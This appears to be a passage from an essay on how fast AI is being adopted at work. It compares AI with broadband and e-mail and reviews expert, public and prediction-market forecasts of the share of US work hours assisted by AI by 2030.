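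AI's reliability is harder to judge than a network's, which slows adoption. A broadband line that works for one office will usually work for the office next door, and both can tell when it fails. An AI system may handle one firm's contracts well and make subtle errors in another's, so each firm has to run its own tests and keep checking. A good reputation spreads among AI users as it did among broadband users, but a new customer can learn less from it.

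A telephone or an e-mail account becomes more useful as other people get one, and eventually it is awkward not to have one. ChatGPT was useful even to its first user, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor consider it unfair to compare it with Facebook or Instagram, which are not much use until a person's friends join. The lack of this effect helps AI spread at first but may slow it later. A shop without AI can still serve customers who use it, whereas a shop without e-mail in 2010 lost customers who wanted to write to it. The last third of firms may therefore feel less pressure to adopt AI, unless their competitors charge lower prices.

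### Forecasts of working time

Most forecasts count users or firms, but a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicts how much people will use AI at work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030. The general public expected 10%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

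The panel chose a measure that both sides of the dispute can accept. Its question refers to the estimates that Bick and colleagues publish with the St. Louis Fed. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite these estimates, and Narayanan co-wrote the panel's report.

The experts' forecasts have been close so far. They predicted that AI would assist 4% of work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction market based on the panel's question. Steady growth between those figures would put the share at about 6% in mid-2026, and the survey's estimate for the second quarter was 6.3%. To reach the median expert's forecast of 18% by mid-2030, the share has to grow by about 30% a year, slightly slower than its growth of about 33% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026.

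That trend will be hard to sustain by adding users alone. In mid-2026 about 39% of workers used generative AI in a given week, and the average weekly user spent about 16% of working time with it, a share that has hardly changed since late 2024. Even if 75% of workers use it weekly by 2030, they will have to spend 24% of their time with it to bring the share of all working time to 18%. The public's forecast of 10% would be roughly met if 63% of workers used AI every week and each used it as much as today's weekly users do. The gap between the experts and the public is therefore roughly the difference between more people using AI and more people using it for more of their work.

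Traders in the prediction market were more optimistic than the panel. Their median forecast was a little above 20% of hours. The listed bands went up to 50%, and traders put a 20% chance on a result outside them. The market was small, so its prices may reflect the views of a few people.

*US worker AI use in these years*, an online Metaculus forecasting question with 41 participants, asks how many American workers will use AI every day. One argument listed there is that, judging by the PC's history, about 30% will do so by 2030, twice the 15% that Gallup found in the second quarter of 2026. Another is that daily use may level off fairly low, because people in construction, restaurants and hospitals can't rely heavily on AI for much of their work.
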